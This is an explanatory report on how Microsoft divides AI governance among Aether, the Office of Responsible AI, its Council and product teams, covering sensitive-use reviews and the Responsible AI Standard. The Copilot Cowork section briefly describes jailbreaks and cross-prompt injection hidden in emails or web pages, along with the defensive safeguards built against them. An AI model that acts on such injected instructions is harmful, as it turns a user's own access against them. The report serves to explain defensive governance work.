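# Microsoft's Aether Committee and Office of Responsible AI: who advises, who sets the rules and who applies them

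## What each body does and how the roles were divided

Microsoft divides its internal governance of AI among several bodies. The Aether Committee is an advisory group of researchers, engineers, lawyers and policy specialists from across the company. The Office of Responsible AI (ORA) writes company-wide rules for AI and runs the review of its riskier uses. The Responsible AI Council, which Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer lead together, oversees the program at executive level. Product engineering teams apply the rules. The senior leadership team around the chief executive, Satya Nadella, is above all these groups, and a board committee oversees the company's AI policies.

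"Responsible AI" is Microsoft's own term for this work. Natasha Crampton, who heads ORA, defined it in a May 2023 blog post, *Reflecting on our responsible AI program*, as the steps the company takes to make its AI systems live up to its AI principles. Nearly all public information about the arrangement comes from Microsoft or its staff, whose accounts sometimes differ on dates, names or membership. There is little outside reporting, though a 2020 magazine article bears directly on how much power Aether ever had.

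### Aether's founding and the six principles

Eric Horvitz, a technical fellow and research director at Microsoft, founded Aether with Brad Smith, the company's president, and became its chair. Sources differ on the year. The *Aether Committee* page on Horvitz's website dates the founding to 2016, as does Microsoft's 2020 fact sheet, *Our approach to responsible AI*. A later post on Microsoft's news site says the committee launched in 2017, and Crampton also gave 2017 in an interview with Microsoft's British news site. Horvitz's page also treats 2017 as the committee's first year, so the founders most likely set it up in 2016 and it started work in 2017.

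Aether stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", according to Horvitz, or "AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research", according to Microsoft's fact sheet.

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, and within days users had turned it into a source of hateful posts. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* (2020) presents this failure as the wake-up call for a company with few internal controls on AI. It traces Microsoft's later policies to an essay that Nadella published in the online magazine Slate about three months after the release. In their foreword to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), Smith and Crampton say that Nadella set the company on a principled course in 2016, but they do not mention Tay. IT Pro's view that Tay was the cause is an interpretation, but a plausible one.

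Aether's first lasting contribution was to Microsoft's AI principles, the six values that the company formally adopted in 2018. The size of that contribution is unclear. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) dates the first draft to 2016. If Aether only started work in 2017, it inherited and revised an existing draft, which fits Horvitz's phrase "development and refinement". The news-site post likewise credits the committee with helping to craft the principles.

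Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, a page for customers, explains the six in short definitions:

- **Fairness:** AI systems should treat everyone fairly and should not affect similarly situated groups of people in different ways.
- **Reliability and safety:** systems should work as their designers intended, respond safely to conditions nobody foresaw, and resist harmful manipulation.
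- **Privacy and security:** Microsoft should protect data and models and preserve people's right to privacy.
- **Inclusiveness:** the company should deliberately include the full range of communities.
- **Transparency:** Microsoft should be open about why and how it builds a system, what the system's limits are, and how it reaches decisions.
- **Accountability:** the company answers for how its technology operates and affects the world.

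Few people would object to any of these, but an engineer can't learn from them whether a particular feature may ship, so somebody has to answer that question.

### The 2019 transfer from Aether to ORA

At first Aether ran a review process as well as giving advice. One of its working groups proposed the criteria for identifying sensitive uses of AI, meaning those that could do serious harm, and Aether set up the program for reviewing them. According to Horvitz, the working group took new and difficult cases to the full committee. If questions remained, the committee took them to Microsoft's senior leadership, often with several options and the trade-offs of each. Senior leadership therefore had the final say on the hardest questions.

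According to IT Pro, Aether in this period was a purely advisory body that promoted rather vague principles and could neither make policy nor enforce it. The article says these limits soon became clear and Microsoft responded by creating ORA. This is compatible with Horvitz's account, in which Aether "helped to spawn" the new office. A committee of experts is well suited to debating hard cases but poorly suited to running a compulsory process across a company where, by Crampton's count, more than 145,000 employees took the introductory responsible AI training in 2020 alone.

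The better-supported year for ORA's creation is 2019, which Horvitz and Crampton both give, although IT Pro says 2018. IT Pro's own article says Crampton has been in charge since July 2019, and Microsoft (2021), in a post by Crampton, counted its reviews of sensitive uses from that month.

Crampton had been Aether's chief counsel before she took the job. The review of sensitive uses also moved to the new office and became more formal there. ORA also took charge of the company's engagement with outside policymakers and of the Responsible AI Standard, the internal rulebook that turns the six principles into requirements. ORA wrote the Standard with help from Aether's experts.

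Aether kept the advisory work. Horvitz says it now advises senior leadership, ORA, and the engineers who work on responsible AI on new questions. It still has its working groups of specialists and still organizes long studies of emerging technologies. Crampton told IT Pro that ORA is "the governance complement to the advisory function" of Aether. Aether lost the review process but still contributes to decisions on individual cases. Microsoft's undated training course on AI governance, which uses the company's own structure as an example, credits lessons from Aether and its working groups with a key part in decisions to refuse or limit sensitive uses.

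### ORA's four functions

The 2020 fact sheet and the training course list the same four functions for ORA.

ORA's first function is internal policy. It sets the company-wide rules and defines who is responsible for what, including the roles of the governing bodies, so it designs much of the structure it belongs to. The second function, enablement, is preparing people at Microsoft and among its customers and partners to follow the rules, and includes staff training. The third, case management, is the review of sensitive uses, which ORA took over from Aether. The fourth, public policy, is helping to shape new laws, norms and technical standards for AI.

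Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* lists the same work as five functions instead of four because it separates writing rules from designing governance structures.

Keeping these jobs together makes sense because an office that sees the difficult cases learns where its rules are too vague. In the 2025 report, Microsoft lists the results of its pre-deployment reviews among the things that prompt ORA to write new policy. The combination also has a drawback that Microsoft's descriptions leave out. The office that sets conditions on a risky product also coaches the teams that want to release it, and it speaks for the company when governments consider what the law should require of such products. ORA is therefore not a detached judge, though none of this shows that it is lenient.

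In the May 2023 post, Crampton wrote that she reports to Smith, who is now vice chair and president. According to Microsoft's corporate responsibility page, Smith sits on the senior leadership team and reports to Nadella. ORA therefore reports through the company's president rather than through the executives whose products it reviews. This gives the office some distance from product deadlines, although everyone in that reporting line works for Microsoft.

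### The Responsible AI Council

Smith also leads the Responsible AI Council with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer. In a 2023 post, Crampton credited Nadella with supporting the council's creation and said its purpose was to oversee responsible AI work across the company. She described Scott's job at the time as setting the company's technology vision and overseeing Microsoft Research, while ORA reports to Smith. The pairing deliberately gives a senior sponsor on the council to each of the two main interests in any dispute over a product, building it and restraining it.

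Crampton wrote in 2023 that the Council met "regularly", and Microsoft specified in its 2025 and 2026 transparency reports that the meetings are quarterly. Four meetings a year are enough to follow progress and settle questions of direction, but too few to rule routinely on individual products, given that Microsoft's teams submitted more than 1,300 generative AI cases for expert guidance in 2024.

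It is less certain who sits on the Council, because Microsoft's descriptions have changed. In May 2023 Crampton said it brought together representatives of the research, policy and engineering teams dedicated to responsible AI, including Aether and ORA, and senior business leaders accountable for putting the rules into practice. Microsoft's newest account, the *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), released on September 1, describes a Council of corporate vice presidents from all areas of the business, including engineering, sales and business functions. Selected leaders in each division support them and put policy updates into effect. The report's description of the membership does not mention Aether or ORA.

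One reading is that the experts lost their seats and the Council became a meeting of line executives. The 2025 report lends this some support by describing "Responsible AI CVPs", corporate vice presidents who serve on the Council and are accountable for whether their own groups follow the rules. It also puts ORA and the divisions' responsible AI leaders and champions in a "Governance Community". It places Aether outside that group, in a wider "Responsible AI community" with Microsoft Research and the team that attacks Microsoft's AI systems to find their weaknesses.

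Alternatively, only the wording may have changed. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, which links to the 2025 report and so cannot be older than it, still describes the Council as a forum for business leaders and representatives from research, policy and engineering. Crampton's office might well attend every meeting without counting as a member. On balance, the Council seems to have shifted towards executives who are responsible for products, but it is unclear whether Aether still has a seat.

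The board of directors is above the Council and oversees responsible AI through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee. The committee's charter, as quoted on Microsoft's corporate responsibility page, includes helping the board oversee policies, programs and risks in areas such as privacy, digital safety and responsible AI. According to the 2025 report, Microsoft regularly reports its progress to the committee and asks for its guidance. The 2026 report says the company's responsible AI leaders meet the board through the committee, so that directors can see the progress and consider AI in wider discussions of strategy and risk. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that directors vote on products.

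### Engineering teams and the end of a separate ethics team

Most of the daily work happens far below this level. In the 2021 post, Crampton compared the structure to a hub with spokes, a model Microsoft had already used for privacy, security and accessibility. The hub then consisted of Aether, which provided expertise; ORA, which handled policy; and Responsible AI Strategy in Engineering (RAISE), which built the systems and tools engineers needed to follow the process. The spokes were in the engineering and sales teams, where appointed champions help their colleagues apply the rules.

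Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* gives engineering teams the job of telling the policy side whether a proposed rule is technically feasible, so they advise on the rules as well as having to comply with them.

In 2022 Microsoft moved some members of its Ethics & Society team, a separate group that had done early work on responsible AI, into user research and design teams. It then closed the rest of the team, which affected seven people. Crampton defended the decision in the May 2023 post, arguing that a single team or discipline could not meet the company's goals and that experts had to work alongside the people building the products. According to the post, nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time.

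Crampton's argument is reasonable but incomplete. Specialists inside a product team see problems early, when they are easier to fix, but they are also less free to object to the product than specialists outside the team. The more Microsoft relies on embedded staff, the more it needs the bodies outside the product groups to have real authority.

### Who can stop a product

The table shows how Microsoft, Horvitz and IT Pro describe the division of roles. "Unclear" marks points that their accounts do not settle.

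| Body | Advises on | Decides | Carries out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aether Committee | New questions, risks and opportunities in AI, for senior leadership, ORA and engineering teams | Nothing binding, according to IT Pro | Research, tools, guidance and studies of emerging technologies |
| Office of Responsible AI | Legal and regulatory requirements, for teams across the company | Company-wide rules and roles. **Unclear:** whether it can stop a product on its own authority | The review of sensitive uses, training and public policy work |
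| Responsible AI Council | **Unclear:** it discusses the hardest problems, but Microsoft does not describe it as an adviser | **Unclear:** Microsoft describes oversight, not a list of powers | Quarterly checks on the company's progress |
| Senior leadership | Not an advisory body | The AI principles, and the most sensitive, novel and significant cases. **Unclear:** which cases reach it | **Unclear:** Microsoft describes its accountability, not its tasks |
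| Engineering teams | Whether rules are technically feasible | Product design, within the rules. **Unclear:** whether a group's vice president can contest a requirement | Building products, applying the Standard and reducing risks |

The firmest statement about final authority is in the training course, where Microsoft names the senior leadership team as the final decision-maker on the most sensitive, novel and significant matters in developing and deploying AI, which presumably includes the power to say no. This fits IT Pro's 2020 description of ORA and Aether sorting the cases and passing recommendations upwards.

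ORA's own power is less clear. In its 2025 report, Microsoft writes that the review of a sensitive use ends in requirements, which often go beyond the ordinary rules. A team that cannot meet a requirement presumably cannot release its product, which may amount to a veto in practice, but the descriptions of ORA's role include no formal veto. They also include no explanation of what happens when a vice president disputes a requirement, or whether the dispute goes to the Council, Smith or the full leadership team.

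Microsoft has refused business on these grounds. In the 2021 post, Crampton wrote that the company had turned down a California police department that wanted to use real-time facial recognition on patrol, and said it drew this red line in 2018. ORA did not exist then, and Aether ran the reviews. If IT Pro is right that Aether's advice was not binding, Microsoft's executives made the decision to turn the department down, on the committee's advice.

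## How a sensitive use of AI is reviewed

A product gets Microsoft's special review only if somebody recognizes it as a Sensitive Use, so a lot depends on the definition. There are three criteria, and meeting any one of them is enough. In its 2025 and 2026 reports, Microsoft gives an example of each:

- **Legal status or life opportunities:** the system could seriously affect a person's legal position or chances in life. One example is software that sets priorities for access to healthcare.
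- **Physical or psychological injury:** the system could cause significant harm to body or mind. A safety alert system in an industrial workplace qualifies, presumably because a missed alert could get somebody hurt.
- **Human rights:** the system could restrict or undermine people's ability to exercise their rights. Computer vision in a public space, for instance, could restrict the right to assemble.

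Horvitz's *Aether Committee* page has a longer version, in which legal status includes whether the law treats someone as a minor, a guardian or a citizen. Life opportunities include credit, education, employment, housing, insurance and welfare benefits, and the terms on which a person gets them. The rights listed include freedom of movement and protection against arbitrary interference with privacy.

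Horvitz calls the criteria, which date from 2017, remarkably stable, but the threshold seems to have changed. On Horvitz's page, the use or misuse of a product must have a "significant probability" of causing the harm. In its 2025 report, Microsoft includes any system whose foreseeable use or misuse *could* cause it. Read literally, the newer wording is much broader, since many products could injure somebody but few are likely to. Both versions cover misuse, so a team can't avoid review by saying it intended a harmless use.

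### The route under Aether

While Aether ran the program, a Sensitive Uses committee with members from several fields heard each case first. The committee went through the product in detail, considered how it might behave badly or how people might abuse it, and compared the case with earlier decisions. It then wrote guidance for the product team and for the company. Precedent matters because the criteria determine only which cases deserve a review, not how to decide them.

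The hardest cases then went to the full Aether Committee and, if necessary, to senior leadership. The executives received a summary of the case and the results of both discussions, often with the options and their trade-offs, so they could make the choice themselves rather than just approve a recommendation.

### Facial recognition sales that Microsoft declined

Horvitz writes that these reviews led Microsoft to decline or limit some customer engagements, but he names none. Smith gave more detail about facial recognition at a Stanford University conference in April 2019. *Microsoft Refused to Sell its Facial Recognition Tech to California Police*, published by Tom's Hardware, reports that a California police department wanted to scan the face of everyone its officers stopped, and that Microsoft turned it down and told it the technology was not the answer.

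Smith described another refusal at the same conference. Microsoft had turned down a request to install facial recognition in the capital of a country that Freedom House, a nonprofit that rates political freedom, classed as not free. Smith said the system would have suppressed freedom of assembly, a reason very close to the wording of the human rights criterion. Weiss (2019) reported that Microsoft did sell the technology to an American prison, because a prison was a more self-contained environment. Microsoft's decision on the same software could thus depend on where it would be used, which is the reason for reviewing uses and not just technologies.

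These refusals are hard to check because a Microsoft spokesman declined to name the customers (Claims Journal, 2019). At that point the company had not ruled out sales to police. The next year, Smith pledged not to sell facial recognition to US police departments until the country had a national law on it "grounded in human rights" (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). He did so only after IBM and Amazon had acted, so outside pressure may explain the timing better than any internal review does.

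Microsoft also limits sales without refusing them. Its 2025 report lists facial recognition among its "limited access" services, which only approved customers may use. Government agencies must first meet strict criteria.

### The route under ORA

After the review program moved to ORA in 2019, a dedicated staff took over the casework. Teams across Microsoft now notify ORA when a system meets one of the criteria, and ORA's Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team takes the case. Its members have backgrounds in engineering, cybersecurity, law, social science, international relations and other fields. For complex questions they can call on the Sensitive Uses Panel, a group of specialists from Microsoft's research, policy and engineering organizations.

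The team works with the product's developers to identify risks and plan tests, and then issues requirements. For Smart Impression, a feature that drafts the summary section of a radiology report, the main worry was that a draft might not match the radiologist's own findings. To meet ORA's requirements, the developers kept the feature off until a radiologist invokes it and prevented drafts from entering a patient's record without the radiologist's review and approval.

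More than 100 radiologists tried Smart Impression in a private preview that covered 40,000 reports. By the end of a later public preview, radiologists were accepting half of the drafts unchanged and almost three quarters with no more than minor edits. Microsoft presents this as a success, and it may be one, but the acceptance rate would also be high if busy doctors trusted the drafts too much. Microsoft names over-reliance as a common concern in its health reviews.

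The main change from Aether's process is in what a review produces. Horvitz describes guidance with "potential gating", meaning that reviewers might hold a product back, while Microsoft now describes requirements that go beyond its ordinary rules. Specialists heard the cases themselves under Aether, but now they support ORA's staff. The process still depends on product teams to notice and report sensitive cases.

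### Restricted uses and generative AI releases

Sensitive Use status leads to closer scrutiny, but most of the sensitive products that Microsoft describes in its reports were sold or put into use. Microsoft treats restricted uses differently. Its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure to an international reporting scheme, defines them as uses subject to specific restrictions, typically on development or deployment. The Office of Responsible AI draws up the list of restricted uses and updates it periodically.

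Microsoft's 2026 report says more bluntly that deployments in restricted categories "cannot proceed", but that wording comes from its rules for deploying other companies' AI applications. The 2025 definition leaves room for partial restrictions, so the safest reading is that a restricted use can't go ahead in the form that the restriction covers.

Microsoft added to the list because of the EU's AI Act, which bans practices such as social scoring. Before the bans took effect in February 2025, the company sent its engineering teams a set of questions to find existing systems that might violate them. Experts checked the answers and followed up where something was unclear. Microsoft kept the questions in its internal workflow tool, so teams with new systems answer them too. Because the law already prohibits these uses, a Sensitive Use review doesn't have to weigh whether to allow them.

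Microsoft runs a separate review before it releases generative AI products, which produce text, images, sound or other content. This review applies whether or not the product meets one of the three criteria. Employees answer a few factual questions, and the tool uses their answers to assign a risk level and matching requirements. Experts then give guidance on the team's plans for handling risk. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 cases for this review between July 2025 and June 2026. Automatic sorting makes that volume manageable, but a wrong answer could give a risky product too low a risk level. Microsoft says it has added quality checks to the process.

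Some products, such as Smart Impression, need both reviews because they are generative and their use is sensitive. A simple drafting aid may need only the generative AI review, while a conventional facial recognition system for police would need only the Sensitive Use review.

### Copilot Cowork in 2026

Copilot Cowork is an AI agent, meaning it carries out tasks instead of just answering questions. It works inside Microsoft 365, the company's suite of office software. A user describes a job in ordinary language, and Cowork does it, for example by sending emails with attachments or arranging meetings.

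Microsoft writes in its 2026 report that Cowork qualified for Sensitive Use review because of its "agentic capabilities". But none of the three criteria mentions agents or autonomy, and Microsoft doesn't say which one Cowork met. An agent with access to office email could plausibly affect someone's job, which would bring it under the life opportunities criterion. Or ORA may now treat a high degree of autonomy as enough reason for review by itself.

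ORA's Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team, whose job is to attack the company's systems, identified the main risks:

- **Jailbreaks**, which are prompts that users craft to get a model past its safety rules.
- **Cross-prompt injection**, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email.
- Harmful content.
- Poor accuracy and robustness.

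Injection is especially serious for an agent like this because the attacker may not need access to the user's account if the agent can read a poisoned message and act on it.

The product team then built its own tests of whether Cowork could detect and avoid harmful output, how well it resisted jailbreaks and injections, and whether it kept to its task and the relevant source material. Microsoft reports "a higher degree of resistance" with no loss of performance. It gives no figures and doesn't say what it was comparing against, so this is weak evidence about how often an attack would still succeed.

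The team added several safeguards to those already in Microsoft 365. Cowork must get explicit approval before it sends or modifies content, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. It can access only the data and functions that the user can access. It refuses to evaluate an employee's performance or to profile people by protected characteristics. It also treats outside data with caution, warns the user about suspected injections, and labels its output so recipients know AI helped produce it.

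The exception to the approval rule matters because a user who tells Cowork to answer a batch of emails may have approved sending the replies before any of them exist. The limit on access helps less than it might seem to, because a senior manager's account can have access to a great deal.

Microsoft first offered the Cowork agent to a smaller group of users through its Frontier program in late March 2026, collected their feedback, and made the agent generally available in June. It also published a document on Cowork's capabilities, limits and intended uses. Microsoft doesn't say which safeguards ORA required and which the developers had already planned, so it is hard to tell from this case what the review changed.

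Copilot Health, which lets people combine health questions with their medical records and data from wearable devices, fits the criteria more obviously. ORA and the developers worried that it might rely on poor sources or answer without asking for missing facts. A person with calf pain, for example, might not think to mention a recent long-haul flight. The developers designed it to ask follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May 2026 Microsoft released it only to selected US adults, to match the group that had taken part in its user research.

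### How many cases there are, and how they end

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 Sensitive Use submissions since 2019. More than 450 of them, almost a quarter, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved agents or autonomy in office work. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and of these about a fifth were in healthcare and life sciences and a tenth in financial services.

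Microsoft breaks these cases down by technology and industry, but it doesn't report how many ORA refused, changed or approved as submitted. The total number of cases therefore doesn't show how often ORA turns products down. The products that Microsoft describes at length, including Smart Impression, Cowork and Copilot Health, don't show this either, because they all reached users. A count of refusals would be the most useful single number Microsoft could add, although it would miss the ideas that teams dropped after an early conversation with ORA.

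### The Emerging Technologies program

Another weakness of case-by-case review is that it starts only when a team has something to submit, and by then other teams may be building something similar. In 2025 ORA launched its Emerging Technologies program to examine new capabilities before Microsoft has formal policy on them. Its subjects include memory, which lets an assistant retain information about a user between conversations, and computer use agents, which operate software on a person's behalf.

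The program produces what Microsoft calls "early steer" guidance for engineers. Some of this guidance later becomes formal policy. Until then, engineers have advice based on limited experience, which is probably better than no advice while the technology spreads. ORA's team had already drafted guidance on audio systems, image editing and agents in 2024, so the program's launch in 2025 seems to have expanded existing work.

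### The joint safety board and the India test

Microsoft also shared a review process with OpenAI, a company in which it has invested billions of dollars. In a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) wrote that the two companies had set capability thresholds for advanced models. A model that reached a threshold had to be reviewed before its first release or a later deployment. The companies established the process in 2021, ran it through a joint Deployment Safety Board, and used it for GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the Bing chatbot.

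ORA's review starts from the harm a particular use might do to people, and it can apply to any AI system at Microsoft. The joint board started from how capable a model was, dealt only with the most advanced models, and gave OpenAI a part in decisions about products Microsoft wanted to release. A Bing feature built on GPT-4 could in principle need both reviews.

There is good evidence that Microsoft once used GPT-4 without the joint safety board's approval. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, says that Microsoft tested the model in India without this approval and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, failed to tell OpenAI's own board of directors. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports similar testimony from Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, in Musk's lawsuit against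 the company. She said under oath that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it.

According to CryptoRank's account of the testimony, Campbell's objection to the test was about precedent, and the model posed no major risk. Campbell wanted "good safety processes in place we know are being followed reliably".

Hagey drew on insider accounts and Campbell worked at OpenAI, so the evidence comes largely from OpenAI's side of the partnership. It is less disputed that early tests took place in India. Fortune (2023) reported that users there seemed to have met the chatbot months before it became notorious in February 2023. Semafor reported that Microsoft said that month it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models". Microsoft's statement confirms testing in the country but doesn't address whether a later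 test used GPT-4 or had the board's approval. Semafor also criticized Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian tests at first, which it considered a breach of the company's own transparency principle.

The accusation suggests that Microsoft could agree to have a model reviewed before release and then deploy it without waiting for the review. But it concerns the joint board, so it isn't evidence that anyone bypassed ORA.

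## How the Responsible AI Standard is written and applied

The Responsible AI Standard applies to every AI system at Microsoft, whether or not it meets a Sensitive Use criterion. Microsoft issued the first version in 2019 and rewrote the standard in 2022 and 2026.

### The 2019 version and its shortcomings

Microsoft released the first version of the Standard internally in fall 2019, shortly after ORA started work. ORA wrote it with help from Aether's experts, and engineers contributed mainly by trying it out. According to Crampton's 2021 post, ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams piloted it. They liked the examples of how AI can go wrong but struggled with open-ended "considerations" and asked for concrete requirements, more tools and templates, and a better fit with how they already built software.

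These complaints point to a serious flaw. If a rule only tells a team to consider fairness, the team can consider it briefly and release the product unchanged, and nobody can show that it broke the rule.

### Who wrote version 2

Microsoft published version 2 of the Responsible AI Standard in June 2022, after about a year of drafting. In a reference guide to the research behind it, Microsoft credits a core group of more than 30 people, including research scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers. ORA wrote the accompanying impact assessment form and its guide with the group's support. The company studied how product teams understood draft requirements and fitted them into their work.

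The guide doesn't name Aether, but it lists four works that Aether's chair, Horvitz, wrote or co-wrote. Some of the research led directly to rules. Microsoft researchers designed a fairness checklist with AI practitioners, and many of its items became requirements. Two other studies showed that Microsoft's intuitions about what data scientists and ordinary users would understand could be wrong. Version 2 therefore requires teams to test whether people who use a system's output to make decisions can interpret it.

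### The speech recognition study

A study from outside the company best explains the fairness rules. Koenecke, Nam, Lake and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. They used about 20 hours of audio, matched by the speakers' age and gender. They measured the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or wrongly adds, divided by the number of words the person said.

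The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's system did best overall, at 0.27 and 0.15, but its error rate was still 1.8 times as high for Black speakers as for white speakers, almost the same ratio as the average. The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so the researchers attributed it to how the systems handled sound rather than to differences in grammar or vocabulary.

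In its post launching version 2, Microsoft accepted the finding and admitted that its tests before release had not adequately covered the different ways people speak. It hired a sociolinguist and tried to collect more varied recordings, which raised the problem of how to gather speech from a community respectfully. The post gives no new error rates, so it doesn't show whether the gap narrowed.

### From principle to tool

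Microsoft says the Standard records the pattern it followed in that repair. Version 2 has four levels. Each of the six principles has one or more goals, 17 in all. Most goals have numbered requirements, and many requirements come with recommended tools. But the privacy, security and inclusiveness goals are each a single sentence that refers teams to older company rules.

Under the fairness principle, the first goal is that a system should provide "a similar quality of service" for different demographic groups. Microsoft (2022) breaks this into nine requirements. A team building a speech recognizer would have to work through them roughly like this:

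1. Identify the groups most at risk of worse service, including groups defined by a combination of factors, such as older Black women.
2. Check whether the training and test recordings include these groups, and collect more where they don't.
3. Choose what to measure, such as word error rate, and on which recordings.
4. Set release criteria: the largest acceptable gap between groups and, if the team wants one, a minimum level of performance for everyone.
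5. Run the test.
6. Reconsider the data, the design and the training method to improve poor results and narrow the gaps, with a lawyer's advice on the trade-offs.
7. Record any justifiable reasons for the gaps that remain, such as background noise.
8. Document the results and decide how often to repeat the test.
9. Tell customers which groups may still get worse service.

For the tests and repairs, Microsoft recommends Fairlearn, a toolkit for assessing and reducing differences between groups, and Error Analysis, which helps engineers find the conditions behind a system's failures. Teams do not have to use these tools to meet the compulsory requirements.

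This is far more concrete than a request to consider fairness, but Microsoft lets the team set the most important number. The 2020 results would have met a limit of "no more than double the error rate". A team that misses its own target must try to improve the system, but this goal doesn't forbid release if a gap remains. The flexibility is reasonable because no single limit would make sense for both dictation software and medical diagnosis. The weakness is that the people who want to release the product also choose the limit used to judge it.

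Version 2 requires a separate evaluation for sensitive uses that demand higher quality than a system's ordinary uses. If a system can't meet the release criteria for such a use, ORA reviews the results and decides "how to proceed". This is the closest version 2 comes to giving ORA a written veto, though it covers only those cases.

### The impact assessment

Teams start applying the Standard by filling in an impact assessment, which they must do before development begins. On the form that Microsoft (2022) released with version 2, they first describe what the system does, where it will operate and its intended uses. For each use, they explain how the system solves the problem, then list the people it affects and how each might benefit or be harmed.

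The team also rates how mature the technology is, how complex the task and setting are, and how much control people will have. The scale for human control has five levels, ranging from systems where people only respond to alerts to systems that can't go ahead until somebody approves their output. The form already put software that writes prose from a prompt among the most complex tasks, because people would struggle to agree on the best answer.

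Later pages cover failures, misuse, known limitations, and the restricted and sensitive uses that may send a case to ORA. The criteria for sensitive uses already had the broad "could" wording, so Microsoft had adopted it by 2022 at the latest. At the end, the team matches each harm to a goal in the Standard or to its own idea for reducing that harm. A team that thinks one of the optional goals doesn't apply must explain why.

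The product organization's own compliance process determines the reviewers, who must approve the assessment before development starts. The team then updates the assessment at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before each new release stage. ORA therefore designs the form but doesn't check every completed copy. That is probably unavoidable in a company of Microsoft's size, but it means the quality of an ordinary product's assessment depends on the reviewers in its own part of the company.

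### The 2022 limits on facial analysis

On the day it published the new rules, Microsoft announced that because of them it would retire the features of Azure Face, its face analysis service, that guessed a person's emotional state, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup.

The goal behind this decision is "fit for purpose", which requires a team to document how well a model's output represents what it is supposed to represent. Emotion detection does badly on this test because software may measure a frown accurately and still be wrong about whether the person is angry. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, doubts about whether such inferences hold across regions and demographic groups, and privacy concerns.

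That argument is weaker for the other features. A smile is visible, so a system can presumably detect one quite well. Microsoft used emotion as its example and didn't justify the others individually, so concern about misuse may explain those better than scientific doubt does. The company ruled out only "open-ended" access to emotion detection for outside developers, which leaves room for narrower uses.

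Microsoft limited facial recognition, which identifies people, but did not withdraw it. After a transition period for existing users, only customers and partners that Microsoft manages directly could have it, and only for uses approved in advance. Microsoft modeled this approach on Custom Neural Voice, a service that makes a synthetic copy of someone's voice. A Sensitive Use review had already led Microsoft to restrict who could buy that service and to add technical checks that the speaker was taking part.

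### The 2026 version

Version 2 came out five months before ChatGPT, and Microsoft soon had to add to it. The company wrote requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on newer capabilities, such as agents, in 2024 and 2025. In its 2026 report, Microsoft describes a "re-engineered" Standard that makes such changes easier.

More than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part, from responsible AI research, engineering and policy as well as security and product development. Microsoft doesn't break down their contributions or name Aether among them, so the committee's role in this version is unclear. The company also analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws during the work. Policy, engineering and research staff jointly maintain the guidance that turns the rules into engineering steps.

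The new Standard has two chapters. The Developer Chapter covers what Microsoft builds, including custom systems for customers, and has separate rules for models, platform services that others build on, and finished applications. The Deployer Chapter, which has no predecessor in earlier versions, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft puts into use, internally or externally. Previously, Microsoft could have bought a badly designed hiring tool without breaking its own development rules.

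Core requirements always apply, while scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as agents or the most advanced models. The first core requirement is to "know" the technology, which includes working out which scenarios it falls under. A chatbot that remembers its users would presumably have to meet both the core rules for applications and the new Sensitive Interactions Policy. Under that policy, teams must use techniques to prevent humanlike behavior, set boundaries against emotional entanglement and give young people extra protection.

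Microsoft can change the rules for agents without rewriting everything else, but a team that misses a scenario also misses the safeguards for it. Microsoft's automatic sorting of generative AI cases carries a similar risk.

The Frontier Governance Framework, which Microsoft first published in February 2025, remains a separate document. It covers advanced models whose capabilities could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale, and sets out how the company tracks, assesses and reduces those risks. The new Standard's model requirements direct teams to the same expectations, so teams shouldn't have to reconcile two sets of rules.

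Microsoft updated the Framework in early 2026 to clarify how it tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. It also disclosed more about its testing and risk modeling. Microsoft says the update did not change operational policy, so the update is better evidence of greater openness than of stricter rules.

Microsoft has published the general requirements of version 2 in full, apart from internal links, references and examples that it removed. For the 2026 version, it has published a description of the structure but apparently not the full text. This is less transparent, because outsiders cannot check, for example, whether the nine fairness requirements remain or whether teams still choose their own limits.

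### The draft Code of Conduct

Two weeks after the 2026 report, the Microsoft AI unit, which develops the company's own MAI models, released a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation. The document is 37 pages long and will guide model development from 2027 onwards, Revell reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). The unit's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, described it as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

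It is unclear how the Code will relate to the Standard. According to *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026), the Standard governs what Microsoft's teams must do, while the Code sets boundaries for how models behave. The 2026 report uses MAI models as examples of the Standard in practice, so the Code will most likely add to the Standard for those models. The two could still overlap on questions such as how humanlike a chatbot should seem, and someone would then have to decide which takes priority.

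### Inside a product group

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated article about the company's IT department, each division has a corporate vice president and a division lead for responsible AI, who connect the division to the Responsible AI Council. Below them, each organization within the division has one or more lead champions in charge of a team of champions. Champions advise engineers, act as their point of contact and review their impact assessments.

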